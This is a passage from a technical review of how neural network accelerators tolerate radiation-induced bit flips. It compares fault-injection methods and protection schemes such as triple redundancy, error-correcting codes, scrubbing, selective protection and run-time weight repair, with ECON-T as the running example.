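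The share of sensitive bits depends on more than network size. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the same study had 459,520 weight bits, and 82.7% of them were sensitive. This network was tested under a stricter definition, which counted a bit as sensitive if flipping it made even one of 8,313 correct classifications wrong.

### When a less significant bit does more damage

FKeras orders bits on the assumption that flipping a more significant bit does at least as much damage as flipping a less significant one. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriFI*, found many exceptions, both within a weight and between weights. They attribute these exceptions to later operations, such as a ReLU, that hide some errors.

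For example, a neuron has a weighted sum of 0.10. One of its weights is 0.25, stored in 4 bits as 0010, and the input to that weight is 1.

| Flipped bit | New weight | New sum | Output after ReLU | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First | −0.75 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.125 |

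Flipping the leading bit changes the weight most, but it pushes the sum below zero, where the ReLU removes most of the error. Even flipping the least significant bit causes a larger output error here. In a negative weight, flipping the leading bit raises the sum instead. For example, it turns −0.25 into 0.75, and the ReLU passes on the whole increase.

These exceptions can make faster search methods miss sensitive bits. BinFI, an earlier method, assumes that the bit order holds within each weight, so it can search for the lowest sensitive bit without testing every bit. In the medium ECON-T network, it missed 676 of the 8,080 sensitive bits.

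PrioriFI starts with the FKeras order but uses the result of each flip to choose the next bit. Its designers measured how well bit order predicts damage on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (right and wrong equally often) to 1 (always right). They also measured how much faster than a random search each method found half of the sensitive bits.

| Network | How well bit order predicts damage | Speed-up, Hessian order | Speed-up, PrioriFI |
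|---|---|---|---|
| Large ECON-T | 0.32 | 22.7 times | 37.5 times |
| Large smart-pixel network | 0.25 | 4.2 times | 6.0 times |
| Large CIFAR-10 network | 0.40 | 7.0 times | 6.7 times |

If the scale is the share of correct predictions minus the share of wrong ones, a score of 0.32 means the bit order is wrong about a third of the time. PrioriFI helped most in the two instrument networks, where the bit order was less reliable, and was slightly slower than the Hessian order for CIFAR-10.

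PrioriFI's speed-ups are too large to apply to the networks and definition of sensitivity in the FKeras study. If 82.7% of a network's bits are sensitive, testing bits in a perfect order finds half of the sensitive ones only 1.2 times as fast as testing them in a random order. For the large ECON-T network, the limit would be about 15 times. The PrioriFI tests must therefore have been run on different networks or with a definition of sensitivity that includes only bits that do more damage.

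Meza, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *SliceFI*, instead reduce the work needed to test each flip. Their tool stores the expected output of each group of layers and recomputes only the group that contains the flipped bit. It measures the bit's importance by how much that group's output differs from the stored one. This can overestimate the damage if a later layer would have hidden the error.

### Top-ranked bits are not the worst case

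The exceptions to bit order also affect tests that flip only the top-ranked bits. In the medium ECON-T network, an engineer following the Hessian order has to test about 18% of the bits to find all of the most damaging 1%. The leading bits fill only the first 17% of that order, so at least one of the most damaging bits seems not to be a leading bit.

Baldi and colleagues used a sensitivity ranking to choose the five bits they flipped in ECON-T and the fusion camera network. The first five bits in the FKeras order are always the leading bits of five different weights, so a different set of five could do more damage than the test showed.

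The quality of the ranking can also distort a comparison between bit widths. Suppose a network with 4-bit weights and one with 8-bit weights are equally fragile, but the ranking identifies the most harmful bits only in the 4-bit network. The 8-bit network then appears more robust only because the bits flipped in it do less harm. Differences in ranking quality could have contributed to the opposite results for Baldi and colleagues' two networks.

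With a network as small as ECON-T, researchers can flip every bit at each precision and compare the largest measured losses. This identifies the worst single flip for the chosen test inputs, but not the worst combination of five flips, because errors can reinforce or cancel each other. ECON-T has about 4 × 10¹⁸ such combinations, too many to test, so researchers reporting results for several flips should name their search method instead of calling the outcome the worst case.

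### What software injection misses on an FPGA

Flipping weights in software does not introduce faults into the circuit itself. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with faults in a real FPGA. They ran 14 image classifiers on AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), a ready-made accelerator circuit that runs different networks on the same hardware.

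The hardware campaign flipped one bit at a time in the part of the FPGA's configuration memory that defines the accelerator. The software campaigns either flipped one bit of a weight or held one bit of the activations at 1. Each campaign used 5,000 faults per network and 500 test images per fault. The table gives the average percentage of faults with each outcome.

| Outcome | FPGA configuration | Weights in software | Activations in software |
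|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only confidence scores change | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of images misclassified | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% misclassified | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Device stops or crashes | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software tests tend to underestimate the impact of faults, but this is true only of faults that have some effect. Of these, 55% in the hardware campaign caused a crash or more than 10% misclassifications, compared with 25% of the weight faults in software. When all injected faults are counted, 7.7% of the configuration flips in hardware were this severe, compared with 25.2% of the weight flips in software.

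The campaigns also used different number formats. The FPGA ran 8-bit integer networks, while the software tests flipped bits in 32-bit floating-point weights, where a flip can make a weight enormous. The comparison therefore can't show how well a software test of 8-bit weights predicts faults in an 8-bit weight memory. Buccellato and colleagues suggest that software injection may still be a valid approximation for faults in the data, but leave this question for future work.

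The hardware campaign produced failures that the software tests could not. A configuration flip can stop the accelerator or break a connection that many calculations share. Of the flips in the wiring, 13.2% caused more than 10% misclassifications, compared with 3.3% of flips in lookup tables. The distribution of outcomes was similar for all 14 networks on the FPGA but varied widely between networks in software. That similarity may not hold for hls4ml circuits, where each neuron can have its own hardware instead of sharing one accelerator.

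Each hardware injection took about 10.5 seconds, mostly to reconfigure the FPGA, compared with 2.8 seconds in software. The 70,000 hardware injections would have taken more than eight days on one board, so the team used three boards.

An FPGA that keeps its configuration in static memory needs both kinds of test. The failure rate from each memory is the number of exposed bits times the flip rate per bit times the fraction of flips that cause a failure. Suppose a design uses 10 million configuration bits and 100,000 weight bits, all with the same flip rate. If 13.65% of configuration flips cause a misclassification or a crash, as on the DPU, the configuration would account for 93% of the failures even if every weight flip caused a failure. ECON-T has no configuration memory of this kind, so a software test of every weight bit covers a much larger share of its lasting faults.

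## Protecting the hardware and repairing faults

Once engineers know how often bits flip and which flips do the most damage, they can choose how to protect the chip. They can keep several copies of each bit, add check bits that locate an error, or reload the memory before many flips build up. Copies and check bits can cover the whole network or only its most sensitive parts.

| Defence | What it corrects | Extra weight storage | What still gets through |
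|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a vote | Flips in one copy of a bit | 200% | Flips in two copies of the same bit |
| Error-correcting code on 64-bit words | One flip per word | 12.5% | Several flips in one word |
| Scrubbing (periodic reloading) | Every flip, at each reload | None, but needs a good copy elsewhere | Flips between reloads |
| Three copies of selected bits | Flips in one copy of those bits | 2% for each 1% of bits | Flips in the other bits |
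| Run-time repair by projection | Large errors that break a trained pattern | None | Small errors |

### Three copies and a vote

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) keeps three copies of a register or circuit, and a voter outputs the value that at least two of them share. If a weight bit is 1 and one copy flips, the copies hold 1, 0, 1, and the voter still outputs 1.

Majority voting among three copies of a bit does not repair a flipped copy. Until that copy is rewritten, a flip in either of the other two leaves only one correct, and the voter outputs the wrong value. A bit with one flipped copy is therefore twice as likely to fail as a single unprotected bit. Write-back prevents errors from accumulating by writing the voter's output to all three copies.

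ECON-T uses voting both with and without write-back, according to *A reconfigurable neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression*. The data path, which gets new data every clock cycle, has three copies of each register and one voter, without write-back. For the weights, the designers triplicated the whole storage block, including its logic, and used three voters with write-back. A single voter that wrote back a wrong value would corrupt all three copies. With three voters, a fault in one corrupts only one copy, and the next correction repairs it.

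Triplicated registers protect only stored values. If the arithmetic before them produces a wrong result, all three copies can store it. In ECON-T, this affects only one input. On an FPGA with static configuration memory, such errors can persist, so the designer must triplicate the circuit as well as the registers.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds check bits to the data. When a bit flips, the combination of checks that fail identifies its position. The weight 0.75 from the background section is 0110 in 4 bits. A Hamming code, the simplest code of this kind, puts these bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and adds check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group of positions even.

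| Check | Positions in its group | Stored bits | After position 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 (fails) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 (fails) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 (passes) |

Checks 1 and 2 fail, and 1 + 2 = 3, so the decoder flips position 3 back.

This decoder makes the wrong correction when two bits flip. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, checks 2 and 4 fail, and the decoder flips position 6, which was correct. The weight becomes −1.0, further from 0.75 than the −0.75 it would have had without decoding. One more check bit, covering the whole word, lets the decoder detect a double flip but not correct it, and the decoder can still treat three flips as one.

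An error-correcting code needs proportionally fewer check bits when it covers longer words. A Hamming code adds 4 check bits to a single 8-bit weight, an overhead of 50%. The standard code for memory adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits, including one to detect double flips, an overhead of 12.5%. Low-precision weights therefore need less extra storage if they are protected in groups rather than one by one. In 64-bit groups, ECON-T's 13,728 weight bits would need 1,720 check bits, compared with 27,456 bits for two extra copies.

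The code also needs decoding logic. ECON-T uses all its weights in every clock cycle, so correcting them before each use would take 215 decoders in parallel. A single decoder could instead check one word per cycle and write back any correction. It would check all 215 words in 5.4 microseconds, so a flipped bit would affect at most about 215 inputs before it was corrected.

### How often to scrub

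Scrubbing periodically rewrites memory from a good copy, which limits how long a bit flip lasts. When combined with voting or an error-correcting code, it also removes single flips before a second one can defeat the protection.

The table applies ECON-T's design flux and flip rate to its 13,728 weight bits, assuming independent flips and no correction between reloads.

| Time since reload | Wrong bits, no protection | Wrong bits after a vote between three copies | 64-bit words with at least two flips |
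|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.7 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 1 day | 88 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 1 week | 595 | 75 | 177 |
| 30 days | 2,211 | 954 | 215 (all) |

After a month without write-back, the vote gives the wrong value for 954 bits, so three copies are little better than one. With hourly reloads, three copies would produce a wrong bit about once every two weeks, while the code would fail about once a day. Over short intervals, the number of failures per interval grows with the square of the interval's length, so reloading ten times as often cuts daily failures by a factor of ten. The actual ECON-T corrects its copies every few microseconds, which makes independent double flips negligible.

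Bursts weaken the error-correcting code because one particle can flip several bits of the same word. Interleaving four words spreads a burst of four adjacent bits across them, leaving one correctable flip in each. In Ma and Bloom's burst model, only 9% of strikes flip more than four bits. The three copies of a bit also need to be far enough apart that one particle can't flip two of them.

### A small protected network or a large, partly protected one

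Baldi and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a small, less accurate network that needs full protection is better than a large one in which only 6% of the weight bits are sensitive. For weight storage alone, the answer depends on the ratio of their sizes. If the small network has S weight bits, three copies take 3S. If the large one has L, two extra copies of 6% of its bits bring the total to

L + 2 × 0.06 × L = 1.12L

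The large network therefore stores less only if L is below 3S/1.12, or about 2.7 times S.

The table applies this calculation to the three ECON-T variants for which Weng and colleagues counted the sensitive bits. The last column shows the standard 12.5% code for comparison.

| Version | Weight bits | Three copies of sensitive bits | Three copies of all bits | Code over all bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
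| Small | 10,240 | 30,720 | 30,720 | 11,520 |
| Medium | 12,720 | 28,880 | 38,160 | 14,310 |
| Large | 61,344 | 69,384 | 184,032 | 69,012 |

The large version has six times as many weight bits as the small one, so it needs more than twice the storage even with selective protection. The medium version, with 64% of its bits triplicated, stores 6% fewer bits than the small one. A code over every bit takes far less storage for the small and medium versions, and about the same as selective triplication for the large one. With the code, a larger network always stores at least as many bits as a smaller one.

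The arithmetic logic makes the large version even harder to fit. This version has about four times as many weights as ECON-T. If the logic grows in proportion, the early estimate of 1.14 mm² becomes about 4.5 mm², which exceeds the 4 mm² limit before counting any weight registers. It would also exceed the power limit, which the present block nearly reaches. The large version is more accurate, so it could be the better choice on a chip with more room.

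Selective triplication carries two further risks. At ECON-T's flip rate, the large version's unprotected bits would accumulate about 370 flips a day, and flips that are harmless alone may do damage together, so the designer would still need to scrub those bits. Loading new weights can also change which bits are sensitive, but the choice of which registers are triplicated is fixed in the chip.

Triplicating the leading bit of every weight works regardless of the weights' values. In the medium version, this would add 4,240 bits, or 33%, and protect the bits responsible for 71% of the total single-flip damage. The 71% could change with new weights, but flipping the leading bit would still change a weight more than flipping any other bit.

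### When protecting a small fraction fails

Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, report that protecting 1% of the weights can be enough to preserve most of a network's accuracy under bit flips. They kept three copies of the weights that contribute most to the output, which they found by tracing each output score back through the network. With this protection, AlexNet, an image classifier, lost at most 2% of its accuracy on handwritten digits. When they protected the 1% of weights with the largest values instead, accuracy fell below 30%.

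This comparison may be biased, because the paper describes injecting the flips into the critical weights. Protecting those weights would then remove most of the faults in the test, while radiation would also flip bits in the other 99% of the weights.

Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, flipped bits throughout their AlexNet. At a bit error rate (BER) of 10⁻⁴, the network resisted flips well only when they protected every channel, the group of weights that produces one output map. The 32-bit floating-point format helps explain this. At this BER, about 2,160 of the network's 21.6 million weights have their highest exponent bit flipped, and protecting 1% of the weights would prevent only about 22 of those faults. Fixed-point weights have no exponent bits, so selective protection has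 a better chance of working in a fixed-point network.

The same group also found a cheaper alternative to three copies. They calculated each channel twice and compared the results with the range seen in training:

- If one result is outside the range, the network uses the other.
- If both are inside but differ, it uses the smaller.
- If both are outside, it uses zero.

Duplicating channels and choosing the smaller result worked about as well as keeping three copies, with half the extra memory. When out-of-range values in unduplicated channels were also set to zero, duplicating 15% of the channels was enough to tolerate error rates several orders of magnitude higher than the unprotected network could. These rules suit floating point, where faults often produce very large values. In fixed point, most wrong values would stay inside the range, and choosing the smaller result would keep any error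 that lowers a value.

### Selective replication and scheduling on FPGAs

In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues tested selective replication on low-precision networks running on an FPGA. They held one output channel at a time at a fixed value and measured accuracy on 10,000 images. A digit-recognition network with only fully connected layers lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy, while convolutional networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs lost up to 10.8 points.

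They then calculated the extra arithmetic needed to triplicate every channel whose failure lowers accuracy by more than a chosen limit. Triplicating all channels (full TMR) would add 200%.

| Weight bits, activation bits | Accuracy without faults | Extra arithmetic, 0.5-point limit | 1-point limit | 2-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 79.2% | 173% | 130% | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 82.7% | 186% | 168% | 109% |
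| 2, 2 | 84.3% | 185% | 169% | 109% |

Selective replication saves little arithmetic if the specification allows an accuracy loss of only 0.5 points, because most convolutional channels then need protection. With a 2-point limit, it avoids three quarters of the extra arithmetic in the 1-bit network and almost half in the others. The 1-bit network is the option that needs the least hardware only if a worst-case error rate above 21.8% is acceptable. A stricter limit requires higher precision as well as replication.

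Scheduling can reduce the damage from faults without adding hardware. When an FPGA has fewer processing elements than channels, each element calculates several channels in turn, and a fault in one element damages all of them. In the first layer of the 1-bit network, 32 elements shared 64 channels. The default pairing gave a worst-case accuracy of 74.82% when one element was stuck at zero. Gambardella and colleagues tested different pairs and used an optimiser to find the best arrangement, which raised the worst-case accuracy to 76.70%. Changing the arrangement only requires reordering the weights.

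The search takes longer when more channels share an element. With four channels per element, there are about 635,000 combinations to test for each stuck value, which would take 59 hours on the study's FPGA. Scheduling also can't help a fully parallel circuit, because its channels share no hardware.

These tests used permanent faults, and radiation upsets were left for future work. The results may still be relevant to FPGAs with static configuration memory, where a flipped bit can disable an element until the next scrub.

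*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to whole layers, dividing them between two types of accelerator according to their sensitivity to faults. In simulations of five image classifiers, accuracy under faults rose by an average of 9.8 points, while latency rose by 2.4% and energy use by 3.3%.

### Codes for the bits that matter

Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys, in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, applied a Hamming code only to weights with critical bits. They defined a bit as critical if flipping it reduced accuracy by more than 0.5%. They injected faults into a sample of bits and trained a classifier to predict which of the rest were critical. They stored one extra bit per weight to mark which weights were protected.

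| 8-bit network | Code on every weight | Code on critical weights | Map of protected weights | Selective total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 50% | 0.6% | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18 (photographs) | 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Across eight combinations of network and number format, the selective scheme used an average of 61% less extra memory, and up to 79% less, than a separate code for each weight. The standard code over groups of eight 8-bit weights adds 12.5% to memory and needs no map, so it protects every weight with less extra memory than the selective scheme. However, it can correct only one flip in each group.

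The low totals may also leave many critical bits unprotected. In tests on the 8-bit LeNet-5, the ordinary classifier missed about two thirds of the critical bits. A version adjusted for the rarity of critical bits found nearly all of them but flagged 6.4% of the tested bits, which would mean protecting at least about 6.4% of the weights. An overhead of 0.6% covers only 1.2% of the weights, so the 0.6% figure seems to come from the ordinary classifier.

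Protecting the same bit positions throughout a layer removes the need for the map. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) proposed this approach, choosing the positions separately for each layer. Ma and Bloom tested a simple version that gathers 64 sign bits into each word and adds 8 check bits, for a storage overhead of 1.6%. At BERs between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², it removed 36% of the extra error in the median task, compared with 51% for a code over all bits, which needs eight times as much storage for check bits.

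Another way to save memory is to store the check bits in less important weights. Rahaman and Bhunia protected the four leading bits of the most sensitive 1% of weights with a stronger code, which corrects up to 12 errors in each 127-bit word. The check bits replaced the lowest bits of insensitive weights and took up about 0.9% of the weight bits. Training the network to have fewer sensitive weights reduced the number of check bits needed for the same protection by a factor of 3.7. However, Rahaman and Bhunia did not simulate the code and assumed it would correct every flip it covered.

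*SANAI* (2026) also hides check bits, using large, robust layers to protect small, fragile ones. Both schemes need low-order bits that the network can lose, and a network already reduced to 4 bits per weight has few of these.

### Repairing weights while the network runs

Ma and Bloom train a network so that its weights follow a simple pattern, then use the pattern at run time to find and replace damaged values. Their method needs no copies or check bits, and is meant for ordinary processors whose memory has no built-in error correction.

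The pattern limits how a neuron's weights can vary across its inputs. A sum of 32 fixed waves must reproduce most of the variation, even if the neuron has 128 or 200 inputs. Training penalises the network when more than 5% of the weights' squared size falls outside this pattern, and applies a similar penalty to the activations. It also zeroes blocks of inputs and weights, and reverses the sign of some weights, so that the network learns to tolerate damage.

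At run time, the repair works on one neuron's weights at a time:

1. It calculates the closest match r to the stored weights t that the pattern allows.
2. It gives each weight a score, (tᵢ − rᵢ)² / max(t²), which measures how far the weight departs from the pattern.
3. It looks for damage only if the highest score is above 0.18 and more than twice the average.
4. It sets weights with scores above about 0.35 to zero, calculates the match again, and uses the new values to replace them.

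Suppose the pattern requires four equal weights of 0.5, and a flipped sign bit changes the last to −0.5. The closest set of equal weights has the average value, 0.25, in every position. The three good weights each score 0.25 and the damaged one scores 2.25, so only the last needs repair. Because this average includes the damaged value, the repair sets that weight to zero and recalculates the average. The result, 0.375, replaces the damaged weight and reduces its error from 1.0 to 0.125.

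Ma and Bloom tested the method on six regression tasks, in which a network estimates a quantity:

- house prices
- a synthetic function
- the redshifts of galaxies
- the remaining life of jet engines
- the heat flux at which boiling fails to cool a tube
- the momentum of particle jets in CMS

The networks had about 18,000 to 70,000 8-bit parameters. For each method, the table shows how much longer a protected network could go between reloads than an unprotected one, as the median over the six tasks.

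| Allowed rise in error | Standard code | Run-time repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times | 2.04 times |
| 10% | 1.43 times | 2.06 times |
| 50% | 1.07 times | 1.96 times |

The repair's advantage is largest when damage is severe, because it can replace several wrong bits in a weight while the code corrects only one per word. At lower error rates the code can be better. Between BERs of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², the code removed about half of the extra error in the median task, while the repair removed about a quarter. This comparison also counts any accuracy lost through the special training, whereas the table measures each network from its own undamaged error. The ranking also depends on the share of strikes that cause bursts, as shown in the earlier section on specifications.

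Part of the gain comes from the training. With the same trained network, the repair reduced the extra error by 23%. Compared with a network trained to tolerate faults but not to follow the pattern, the full method reduced the extra error by 14% on average, but made no difference for galaxy redshifts. Without the training penalty on the weights, the repair resulted in worse errors than no protection, so engineers can't simply add it to an existing network.

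The repair catches mainly sign-bit errors. It flagged them about 77 percentage points more often than it flagged undamaged weights, but the difference was only 4 points for errors in the next bit. It wrongly flagged 9% of undamaged neurons, although this raised the error by only about 0.5% when there were no faults.

All the faults were simulated, and none hit the shared scale factors. The code's check bits never flipped, which favoured it in the comparison. The tests injected faults into the memory once and then measured the result, so they don't show what happens if the processor repeatedly writes repaired weights back while new flips occur.

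The computing cost depends on how often the processor repairs the weights. For a layer with N inputs and N outputs, k waves and n inputs processed together, the arithmetic relative to an ordinary network is

1 + 4k/N + 4k/(Qn)

where the processor repairs the weights once every Q passes. With N = 128, k = 32 and Q = 256, this is 2.5 times for one input at a time and 2.0 times for batches of 256. Repairing the weights before every single input raises it to about 130 times. These figures leave out memory traffic and the work of converting the repaired weights back to integers.

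A chip like ECON-T has little room for the extra circuits this arithmetic would need. Each of its eight filters also has only 27 weights, fewer than the number of waves. The first layer of Ma and Bloom's networks had at most 21 inputs, also too few for the weight repair to act on it.
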